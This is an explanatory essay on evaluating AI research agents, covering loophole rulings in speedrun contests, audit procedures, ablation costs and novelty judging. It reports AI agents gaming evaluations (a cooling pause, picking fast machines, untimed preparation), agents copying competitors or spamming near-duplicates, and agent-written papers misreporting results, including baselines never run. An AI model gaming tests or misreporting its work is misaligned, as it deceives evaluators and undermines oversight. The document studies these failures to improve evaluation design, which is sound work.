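The NanoGPT speedrun's organisers have made several rulings and explained each one publicly. After record 21, they banned a setting that relied on long untimed compilation and replaced ten untimed training steps with a standard warm-up on dummy data. According to *modded-nanogpt*, the ban added about 3 seconds to the record program's time and the new warm-up added 0.85 seconds. When the organisers reran the program, its time rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, which matches those estimates. They kept both times in the history and marked the second as a retiming, not a new record.

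Without that retiming, later progress would have been hidden. After another retiming with newer software, record 21 was 3.014 minutes. Records 22, 23 and 24 took 2.990, 2.979 and 2.966 minutes, all slower than the original 2.933. Retiming matters even more when the gains are small. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports lowering the record to 81.2 seconds by saving 0.6 seconds, less than a sixth of what the earlier rule change had added.

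In another case, the organisers accepted results that broke the written rules. Tests showed that records 23 and 24, and very probably 22 and 25, averaged a loss of 3.281, just above the 3.28 target. The rules had excused these entries from statistical testing because they only made the code faster. According to *modded-nanogpt*, the excess probably came from a change that Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, made while retiming record 21. The change would have been easy to reverse, and Jordan upheld all four records.

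The organisers were stricter about a run from January 2025 that took 2.77 minutes, well below the record at the time. It used a different tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), and the rules forbid changing the tokens. The organisers left the run out of the record table, but because the idea was interesting, they described it separately and explained why it doesn't count.

### Choosing a response

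An evaluator who finds a loophole after a run can void the result, subtract the disputed gain, rerun the test under new rules, or judge the result by the test's stated purpose. The choice can completely change the result. Subtracting the disputed gain from Fable's best run left a gain of 7.6%. Voiding the run would have put Fable level with the two models that could not improve on Hiverge's program, and readers would not have learned about the progressive resizing.

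Voiding a result makes sense when little of value remains without the loophole or when the agent has broken a clear rule. It is quick, and it removes the incentive to try a loophole in the hope of keeping part of the gain. In Parameter Golf, voiding did less damage because entrants could resubmit without the cache, and those who did typically scored between 1.10 and 1.15. An agent in a one-off evaluation usually can't resubmit, so voiding its result does more damage.

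Subtraction preserves more information, and Epoch AI used it for Sol's out-of-scope gains. But it requires an ablation, often with many runs. Fulcrum could do 200 runs because each took about two seconds. If each run took 24 GPU-hours, as in the SDPO science experiments, 200 of them would take 4,800 GPU-hours, more than an agent's entire budget in InnovationEval.

Rerunning can mean rescoring the old submissions or giving the agents a new attempt. Rescoring takes far fewer resources if the evaluator has kept the code. *Issues with three cases in validation set fixed* describes how the organisers of a contest on Grand Challenge, a platform for medical-imaging competitions, corrected errors in their test data. They re-evaluated every active submission and removed results from before the correction. But a new score doesn't show what the agent would have done under the new rules. If the agent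 spent most of its budget developing the loophole, it should get another run. If it added the trick after finishing its real work, as Fable did with the cooling pause, a new score is probably enough.

Judging by purpose is the most flexible response and the most open to abuse. It saved four records in the NanoGPT speedrun that a literal reading of the rules would have voided, but it also lets the evaluator decide the outcome after seeing the scores.

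### Fairness to people and comparability across models

Contest entrants spend time and money based on the published rules. Maio had been paying for computing personally and had about $5 left when the cache ruling came. A retroactive ban looks especially unfair when a guide urges people to test the limits of evaluation.

Enforcing what the score already means is different from adding a restriction. When an entry's probabilities add up to more than 100%, its score does not measure bits per byte. The organisers were right to remove such entries, though they should have answered sooner. A new restriction on a valid method, such as a ban on a permitted compiler setting, should normally apply only to later entries, with the old results kept under the old version of the rules.

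People will use an AI agent's score to compare models, so every audit rule has to apply to all earlier submissions, as well as to the baseline and the human reference method. Suppose an evaluator tests one model in March and finds no loopholes, then tests a second in June and removes 40% of its gain after a long audit. The second model may look weaker only because reviewers examined it more carefully.

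Evaluators also tend to investigate high scores and leave low ones alone. This is a sensible use of time, but it means that most corrections will lower the results of successful agents. A determined sceptic could find grounds to reject every improvement. For instance, progressive resizing changes the images the network sees, which a reviewer could call tampering with the data. A reviewer could also reject it because it was already known elsewhere, even though the contest rewards speed rather than novelty.

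A few precautions make this less likely. The people who rule on a method should read a description of it that omits the score and the model's name. They should ask whether the proposed rule would also have disqualified earlier human records. The evaluator should also be able to point to rulings that allowed unusual methods. OpenAI, for example, examined several unusual evaluation methods in Parameter Golf and accepted them, including the entry that kept training during evaluation.

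### Precise rules or a purpose clause

Precise rules let everyone know in advance what counts, and a computer can often enforce them. They also limit the evaluator's freedom to explain away an unwelcome result. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) models an extreme version of this approach in prize contests. The sponsor fixes everything before the first entry, including the number of runs, the required margin, the votes needed to accept a result and the payments, and does nothing afterwards.

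Fixing the evaluator before the run can work when a program can check everything that matters. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026) describes a system for building contests between AI agents. The system accepts a problem only if a program can decide exactly whether a solution is valid and will always give it the same score. Before any agent competes, the system tests the evaluator on a solved case, on published results and on deliberately broken solutions. The user then approves the evaluator, and nobody changes it afterwards. Tests of training methods don't meet these conditions, because scores vary from run to run and no program can decide whether a change is the intended kind of innovation.

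The best precise rules define what the score measures instead of listing forbidden tricks. The NanoGPT speedrun lets entrants evaluate text at any sequence length, as long as they still have a valid probability model of language. That condition would have excluded the faulty caches without mentioning caches. Participants in Parameter Golf later spelled out a related condition, that a prediction may depend only on the submitted files and earlier text. This condition excludes both the faulty caches and standard SLOT. But it would not by itself stop someone from training on the test text before submitting, so even a good definition needs a separate rule about training data.

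A purpose clause states in general terms what the test is for, so the evaluator can discount gains that defeat that purpose. AlgoPerf's "spirit jury" and MLPerf's review committee have similar powers. Such a clause covers loopholes that nobody foresaw, but people and agents can in good faith read a purpose differently. In its messages, Fable distinguished the cooling pause and the search for fast machines from genuine improvements, so a purpose clause would at least have matched its own understanding. But it seemed to consider untimed preparation fair, and it would have needed a precise rule about the clock to know otherwise.

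Human entrants can also disagree about what counts as gaming. Maio found that rented machines with the same type of GPU took from 91 to 216 milliseconds per training step, and discarded the slow ones before each serious run. This was prudent in a contest with a ten-minute training limit. It resembles what Fable did, and whether it is gaming depends on whether the evaluator has promised to hold the hardware equal.

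An evaluation of research agents needs both. Precise rules should decide ordinary cases, and a purpose clause should cover the rest in a form that two reviewers would apply in the same way. For the CIFAR-10 speedrun it might read:

> This test measures how quickly a method trains a network on one ordinary A100. We will not count any gain that disappears when we run the program on other machines of the same type and time everything except a standard warm-up that we run ourselves. If we use this clause, we will publish the reason and add a specific rule to the next version.

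Fable's three tricks fail this test, but progressive resizing passes. METR's instructions did little to change o3's behaviour, so the clause alone won't prevent much gaming. It is mainly useful for scoring.

### A procedure for late discoveries

1. Do pilot runs before the real test. Ask at least one agent to look for loopholes, and let another work normally until it has used its whole budget, since some tricks appear only after the honest ideas run out. Try the scorer on deliberately broken submissions and on the human reference method. Then freeze the rules as version 1.
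2. Keep everything needed to score a submission again, including its code, its logs, the software versions and the type of machine.
3. When someone reports a loophole, acknowledge it publicly on the same day and say when you will rule. Until then, mark the affected scores as disputed so that other entrants don't build on them.
4. Have reviewers write the ruling before they see how it changes the ranking. Prefer a change in the measurement to a ban on one trick.
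5. Put every ruling in a single dated log, with the reason and the results it affects. An entry for the NanoGPT speedrun's timing change might read:

> In version 2, dated February 1, 2025, we banned a compiler setting that moved about 25 minutes of work into untimed preparation, and replaced ten untimed steps with a standard warm-up. Record 21's time rises from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, and the record keeps its place.

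6. Score the baseline, the reference method and all earlier submissions again under the new version. Attach the version number to every score, and never calculate a gain from two different versions. If you can't afford to score everything again, leave the old results in a separate table.
7. Run an agent again if the loophole took up much of its budget. Give every other agent in the comparison the same opportunity.
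8. Publish the raw score and the in-scope score together, with the size of each deduction. For Fable's best program, that would be 1.726 seconds raw and 1.828 in scope, with 0.040 seconds removed for machine selection and 0.062 for untimed preparation.
9. Decide in advance when to give up on a task. If each round of fixes leads to another loophole worth as much as the reference gain, choose a different task or a different measure.

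## Whether scope limits make human review manageable

People auditing the CIFAR-10 speedrun had to work out what the agents had done, and the write-ups in InnovationEval showed that an agent's own account may be misleading. If every submission needs days of an expert's time, an evaluator can test only a few agents. Scope limits might reduce this burden by restricting what an agent can change, so that reviewers have less to check. But they also lead to disputes about what is in scope, and someone still has to judge whether an idea is new.

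### What a reviewer has to establish

Before crediting an agent with a discovery, a reviewer has to answer four questions:

1. **Is the score real?** The gain should hold up on new seeds, with a clean scorer and a fairly treated baseline.
2. **Are the changes in scope?** The reviewer compares the submitted code and data with the rules.
3. **Did the claimed change cause the gain?** A method can contain a new idea that does nothing and a routine adjustment that does all the work.
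4. **Is the idea new to the agent?** An agent that independently reinvents a published method has invented something, but an agent that remembers the paper has not.

| Question | How a scope limit helps | What the reviewer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Is the score real? | The agent has fewer places to hide extra work or tamper | Rule out luck |
| Are the changes in scope? | A program can check file access, model size and network use | Interpret prompts, reward functions and ambiguous code |
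| Did the claimed change cause the gain? | There are fewer changes to separate | Test for changes that affect one another |
| Is the idea new to the agent? | There are fewer earlier methods to compare | Recognise an old idea under a new name |

An evaluator who wants to know about algorithms has to separate them from data work and extra compute, with or without a scope limit. A limit requires someone to rule on what is in scope, but this mostly moves the decision to before anyone knows the scores.

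A narrow limit could even make it harder to tell whether an idea is new to the agent. If an agent is allowed to edit only GRPO's loss function, the obvious first step is to recall the published variations on GRPO.

### What it costs to find the cause of a gain

Suppose an agent submits a method with six changes, and the reviewer wants eight seeds for each version tested. The cheaper test removes one change at a time, so the reviewer trains the full method and six versions that each lack one change. The more thorough test trains every combination, from none of the changes to all six. With *n* changes and *s* seeds, the numbers of training runs are

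one change at a time: (*n* + 1) × *s* = 7 × 8 = 56

every combination: 2<sup>*n*</sup> × *s* = 64 × 8 = 512

If each run takes 24 GPU-hours, as in the SDPO science experiments, the smaller test uses 1,344 GPU-hours and the thorough one uses 12,288. InnovationEval gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours for its entire project.

A scope limit reduces both numbers by keeping some changes out of the method:

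| Changes in the method | Runs, removing one at a time | Runs, testing every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 56 | 512 |
| 3 | 32 | 64 |
| 2 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 |

The limit has to apply while the agent is working. If the agent develops all six changes together and the reviewer deletes three afterwards, the other three may do badly because the agent tuned them to work with the deleted ones.

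#### When changes affect one another

Removing one change at a time measures each change's contribution correctly only if the effects are additive. Suppose the baseline scores 50, and changes A and B both correct the same fault. Either one raises the score to 54, and using both also gives 54. Removing only A leaves the score at 54 because B still corrects the fault, and the same happens in reverse when only B is removed. The measured contribution of each change is therefore zero, although together they produced the 4-point gain.

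Now suppose A and B work only together. Either one alone leaves the score at 50, but both raise it to 56. Removing either change lowers the score by 6 points, so the test credits the two changes with a total of 12 points for a gain of 6.

The interaction between two changes is

*I* = score with both − score with A only − score with B only + score with neither

*I* is −4 when A and B correct the same fault, +6 when they work only in combination, and zero when their effects are additive.

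A reviewer can look for interactions by adding up the losses from removing each change and subtracting the method's total gain. If changes interact only in pairs, the result equals the sum of all the interactions. In the examples, it is 0 − 4 = −4 and 12 − 6 = +6. A result far from zero indicates that removing changes one at a time has given the wrong credit. A result near zero is less informative, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

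The check is also noisy. If there are six changes, and the baseline and each version get eight independent runs, the check's standard error is twice the standard deviation of a single run. If that standard deviation is 1 point, the check will often miss interactions smaller than about 4 points.

For six changes, the reviewer can make better use of about the same compute by training each of the 64 combinations once, which takes 64 runs instead of 56. Every change is then present in 32 runs and absent from the other 32, so the reviewer can compare averages of 32 runs rather than eight. In both examples above, this method attributes half the gain to A and half to B. It leaves the score of any particular combination uncertain, and it fails if some combinations crash. The reviewer needs all 512 runs only if they want to measure every combination precisely.

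Often the reviewer doesn't need to measure each change's effect separately. To test one claimed idea, they can bundle the other five changes and train four versions: the baseline, the idea alone, the bundle alone, and both together. With eight seeds per version, this takes 32 runs however many changes the bundle contains. The reviewer can also calculate the in-scope gain this way, by grouping all the in-scope changes together and all the out-of-scope changes together.

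Limiting which components an agent may edit doesn't limit how many changes it makes. An agent that may edit only the loss function can still add six new terms to it. Evaluators can require each change to have its own on/off switch in the code, so that the harness can test each one separately without anyone having to isolate it by hand.

### How much reading open-ended research requires

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents had almost complete freedom in how they approached their research questions. Grading their papers required experts on each question to spend "days on the review", so the team could study only two papers. The team also spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, according to its summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

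Those hundred hours were more than a decision required, because the team also read the logs to understand why the agents had failed. The original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, so a reviewer who needed only a decision could have stopped much earlier. A paper that seemed to contain a real discovery would have been harder to review, because someone would have had to check it closely before accepting it.

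Bad writing made the papers harder to review. One reviewer found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important", even though the team had asked the agents to make their papers more accessible. A scope limit would not have fixed the writing, but it could have prevented one of the reviewers' main objections, which was that the agents chose small, artificial or hand-picked data. An evaluator can supply the data and keep them fixed. However, choosing good data was part of the research ability that the study was meant to test.

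Even a researcher who knows the task well can misjudge a run. In one series of automated alignment experiments in 2026, teams of four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions per run. The researcher in charge of one run thought it had gone well, and its scores had risen steadily. A closer look showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row, hoping for a lucky score. The researcher had missed this misconduct, though it did little harm to the overall result.

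A researcher also made the opposite mistake, dismissing another run as worthless although it included some real data gathering and tests. In both cases, the team copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve, which revealed what the researcher had missed. An agent can lie, so its answers are best used to decide which parts of the log to read.

Narrowly limiting the code an agent may change doesn't necessarily shorten its logs. Their length depends on how long the agent searches, and an agent that may change only ten lines can still run thousands of experiments. The agents in the May optimizer speedrun ran thousands despite its narrow rules. To reduce how much reviewers have to read, an evaluator also has to cap the number of experiments or have the harness summarise them.

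### What the paper leaves out

Reviewers who read only the agent's final paper would save time but miss many of the problems. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents wrote 117 computer-science papers using a system called ResearchArena. An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave those by Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, an average of 5.45 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

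Other AI reviewers then read the papers along with the code and logs. Average scores fell for all three agents, by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. The two reviewing systems also differed in other ways, so access to the code and logs may not explain the whole drop.

Researchers found more direct evidence when two of them compared each paper's text with the underlying files. The paper contradicted the code or results in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Some papers reported scores for baselines that the agent had never run. In 24% of papers, the experiments departed from the plan or the text, for example by skipping a planned ablation. A reviewer therefore can't determine the cause of a result from the agent's ablation table, and should have the harness repeat the important comparisons.

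Zhang and colleagues limited human inspection to integrity because reviewers can check whether a reported number matches the results file, whereas they considered judgements of novelty inherently subjective. They inspected 117 papers this way, while the team that needed experts to judge whole research projects covered two. The studies differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that checking facts scales much better than judging research.

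Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured more directly how much code and logs help with review. They built an AI auditor to detect faults such as selective reporting and data leakage in work by automated research systems. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the final paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it had the logs and code. A scope limit helps by specifying which files should differ from the baseline, but the reviewer still needs access to them.

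### Telling shallow improvements from deep ones

A reviewer might hope to save effort by examining only the largest gains for novelty. The history of the NanoGPT speedrun suggests that this would not work well. METR (2026) classified all 77 records that people and agents set between May 2024 and March 2026, as training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. One researcher, with help from Claude Code, gave each record a label for depth:

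- **Shallow:** the entrant adjusted a setting or adopted a library, for example by installing a newer version of PyTorch.
- **Moderate:** the change required expertise, such as a schedule that increased the batch size in three phases.
- **Deep:** the idea was new or came from another area in a way that wasn't obvious. In Bigram Hash Embedding, the network receives extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens.
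- **Breakthrough:** the change was a research contribution that others widely adopted, as happened with the optimizer Muon.

A separate label recorded whether the idea was invented in the speedrun, adapted from earlier work or imported directly.

Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. Since speedups multiply, this leaves a factor of about 1.5 for all the deep and breakthrough changes. One entrant gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library. Grouped by origin, imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. A large gain is therefore a poor sign of invention, at least in a contest that began with a lot of catching up to do.

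METR's labels would help reviewers describe what an agent did instead of just calling it "novel" or "not novel". But reviewers can't use "breakthrough" when a submission arrives, because the definition depends on later adoption. The boundary between "moderate" and "deep" is also a matter of judgement, so a second classifier might draw it elsewhere.

Four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four shallow or moderate, and none was an invention, but they resembled recent human records. The public history doesn't show how closely people directed the agents, how much compute the agents used or how many attempts failed. An evaluator who runs the agents can record all of this, so they can judge the results fairly more easily than someone reading a leaderboard.

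One person could classify 77 records partly because each was a specific change to the code, with a description and often a link to the paper behind it. The contest's scope was not especially narrow, since entrants changed the architecture, the attention mechanism, the optimizer and low-level chip code. Small, documented steps may help reviewers as much as a strict limit on which components can be changed. Reviewers have no such steps to follow when an agent submits one finished program after a week of work.

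### How much of the work machines can share

Machines are most useful for checking a submission against a record. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an AI auditor for research that agents submit in a structured format that links claims to experiments. The auditor caught all 23 claims in its test that cited a nonexistent experiment, but only 22% of "orphan experiments", which have no corresponding claim. That weakness matters because an agent can mislead by leaving out failed runs. A program that counts every run in the harness's log would be a better check on omissions.

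An AI monitor can also read far more than a person can. Prime Intellect published its monitor's reports along with the agents' traces and a ledger of every run, so outsiders can check the monitor's work.

Novelty is harder to automate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, propose measuring it as the distance between a solution *s* and the most similar known solution *h*:

*N*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) × min<sub>*h*</sub> *D*(*s*, *h*)

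*C* is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 otherwise. To calculate the distance *D*, one AI model summarises the two methods and another rates how much they differ on six aspects, from 0 (essentially the same) to 4 (a completely different approach). *D* is the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. If the six ratings are 2, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 0, the average is 1 and the distance is 25. Because the novelty score uses the smallest distance to any known solution, a close copy of any one of them gets a low score.

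The researchers tested the measure on 50 sets of programs. Each set had an original, a version with superficial changes and a version with a different algorithm. As it should, the measure gave a larger average distance from the original for the different algorithms (9.75) than for the superficial changes (1.00). The researchers also compared it with human ratings on eight of the sets. People saw some difference between the algorithms in six, but the AI rated two of those six as identical.

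For a test of invention, the larger problem is that the measure shows how unusual a method is compared with a list of known solutions, but not where the agent got it. *InnoGym*'s ten main tasks have between two and five known solutions each, so an agent could copy a published method that isn't on the list and still get a high score. If SDPO were on the list, an agent that reinvented it without having heard of it would get a low score.

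A method can also be unusual because it is bad. The highest novelty score in *InnoGym*'s main results, 83.33, went to a program for classifying cell images that scored 0.09 on performance, against 99.76 for the best known solution. When the researchers asked an agent to innovate on three tasks, its novelty score rose on two, but its performance fell on all three.

An evaluator should test an AI judge of novelty before using it. In October 2026, the research institute Ai2 released a benchmark for such judges, with its data and code. Wiggers (2026) says in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* that the release includes an automated pipeline for building new test sets. An evaluator could use the pipeline to measure a judge's error rate on the kind of research the agents will do. Even an accurate judge would not reveal whether the agent remembered the ideas.

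Related evidence gives little reason to trust AI judges without such a test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The estimated agreement among human researchers was 77%, even though the benchmark kept only pairs on which people had felt confident. Although the task concerns the quality of proposals rather than their novelty, the disagreement among researchers suggests that a single expert's opinion can also be unreliable.

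AI reviewers can find faults without identifying which ones matter. In the study of unpublished NeurIPS submissions, AI reviews raised many of the experts' objections but mixed the decisive ones with minor complaints. The agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting either paper. Both were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

The agent's wording may influence an AI judge too. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) studied 99,245 journal articles and found that abstracts claiming novelty received higher ChatGPT scores in all four broad research areas. Those articles may have been more original, so the study doesn't prove that the wording caused the higher scores. Still, removing phrases such as "we introduce a novel method" before an AI judge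 reads a submission takes almost no effort.

### Do limits save more work than they create?

The strongest argument for scope limits is that they make it easier to tell which change caused a result. Reducing the number of changes from six to three saves 24 runs with the less thorough test and 448 with the more thorough one, and it leaves fewer interactions between changes to check. Programs can also do much of the scope check.

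Boundary disputes are also a serious objection, because reviewers can reasonably disagree about cases such as data filters and detailed prompts. Under scope limits, they have to make a ruling that changes the score, whereas without limits they could describe what the agent did and let readers decide how much it matters.

These disputes are less of a burden when the same ruling applies to many submissions. If writing a limit and settling disputes takes 40 hours and the limit saves five hours of review per submission, the evaluator breaks even after eight submissions. For a benchmark that tests dozens of agents on the same task, the limit is probably worthwhile. For a single task with two agents, as in InnovationEval's uncontaminated test, it would take more time than it saved, although the evaluator might still want it to make the result easier to interpret.

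Experts still have to judge novelty, but scope limits can reduce how often evaluators need to ask them. If novel solutions are as rare as they were in *Beyond Final Scores*, experts who review every submission will spend nearly all their time on routine work. Evaluators can first rule out many submissions by rerunning them, checking their scope and testing them without the claimed change.

The evidence that scope limits save reviewers time overall is indirect. None of the studies described here timed reviewers on comparable submissions with and without a scope limit. An evaluator could do this by giving the same agent the same problem under narrow and open rules, then assigning the submissions to reviewers at random. Planting known faults and copied ideas in the submissions would show whether reviewers also missed more when they worked faster.

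### A staged review

The cheapest checks should come first, so that a submission reaches an expert only if it could plausibly be a discovery.

1. **Prepare before the run.** List the closest published methods. Have the harness record every experiment, and require a separate switch for each change. Ask the agent for a list of claims in a form that a program can partly check. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes such a format, in which each claim comes with its conditions, supporting experiments and a test that could disprove it. An entry might read:

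> The new loss raises accuracy by at least 2 points on the supplied mathematics questions. The evidence is in runs 41 to 56. This claim is false if the average gain on eight new seeds is below 2 points. The idea came from the failed answers in run 17. The closest earlier method we know of is GRPO.

2. **Rerun the submission.** Use new seeds and a clean scorer, and rerun the baseline alongside it. If the gain disappears, record the failure and stop.
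3. **Check the scope.** Let a program compare the files, model size and data sources with the rules. Then have a person read the changed code, prompts and reward functions. Send doubtful cases to the people who rule on the boundary, and add their answer to the public log of rulings.
4. **Test the claimed change.** Train the four versions that separate it from the rest of the method. Test individual changes further only if the answer would affect what you publish.
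5. **Trace the idea.** Search the logs for the names and distinctive features of the methods on your list, and check whether the agent's training data could have included them. Then give an expert a plain description of the method without the agent's name, its score or its claims of novelty. Ask for the closest earlier work, and use METR's labels for depth and origin. If the expert thinks the idea is new, get a second opinion. When training runs cost more than an expert's afternoon, do this before testing the claimed change.
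6. **Check some of the rejected submissions.** If steps 2 to 4 each wrongly reject 5% of real discoveries, about one discovery in seven will never reach an expert. Have experts read a random sample of the rejects, including some with low scores.
7. **Record the hours spent on each step.** Count boundary disputes separately. If they take longer than the limit saves, simplify the rule or report the disputed gains separately in the next version.
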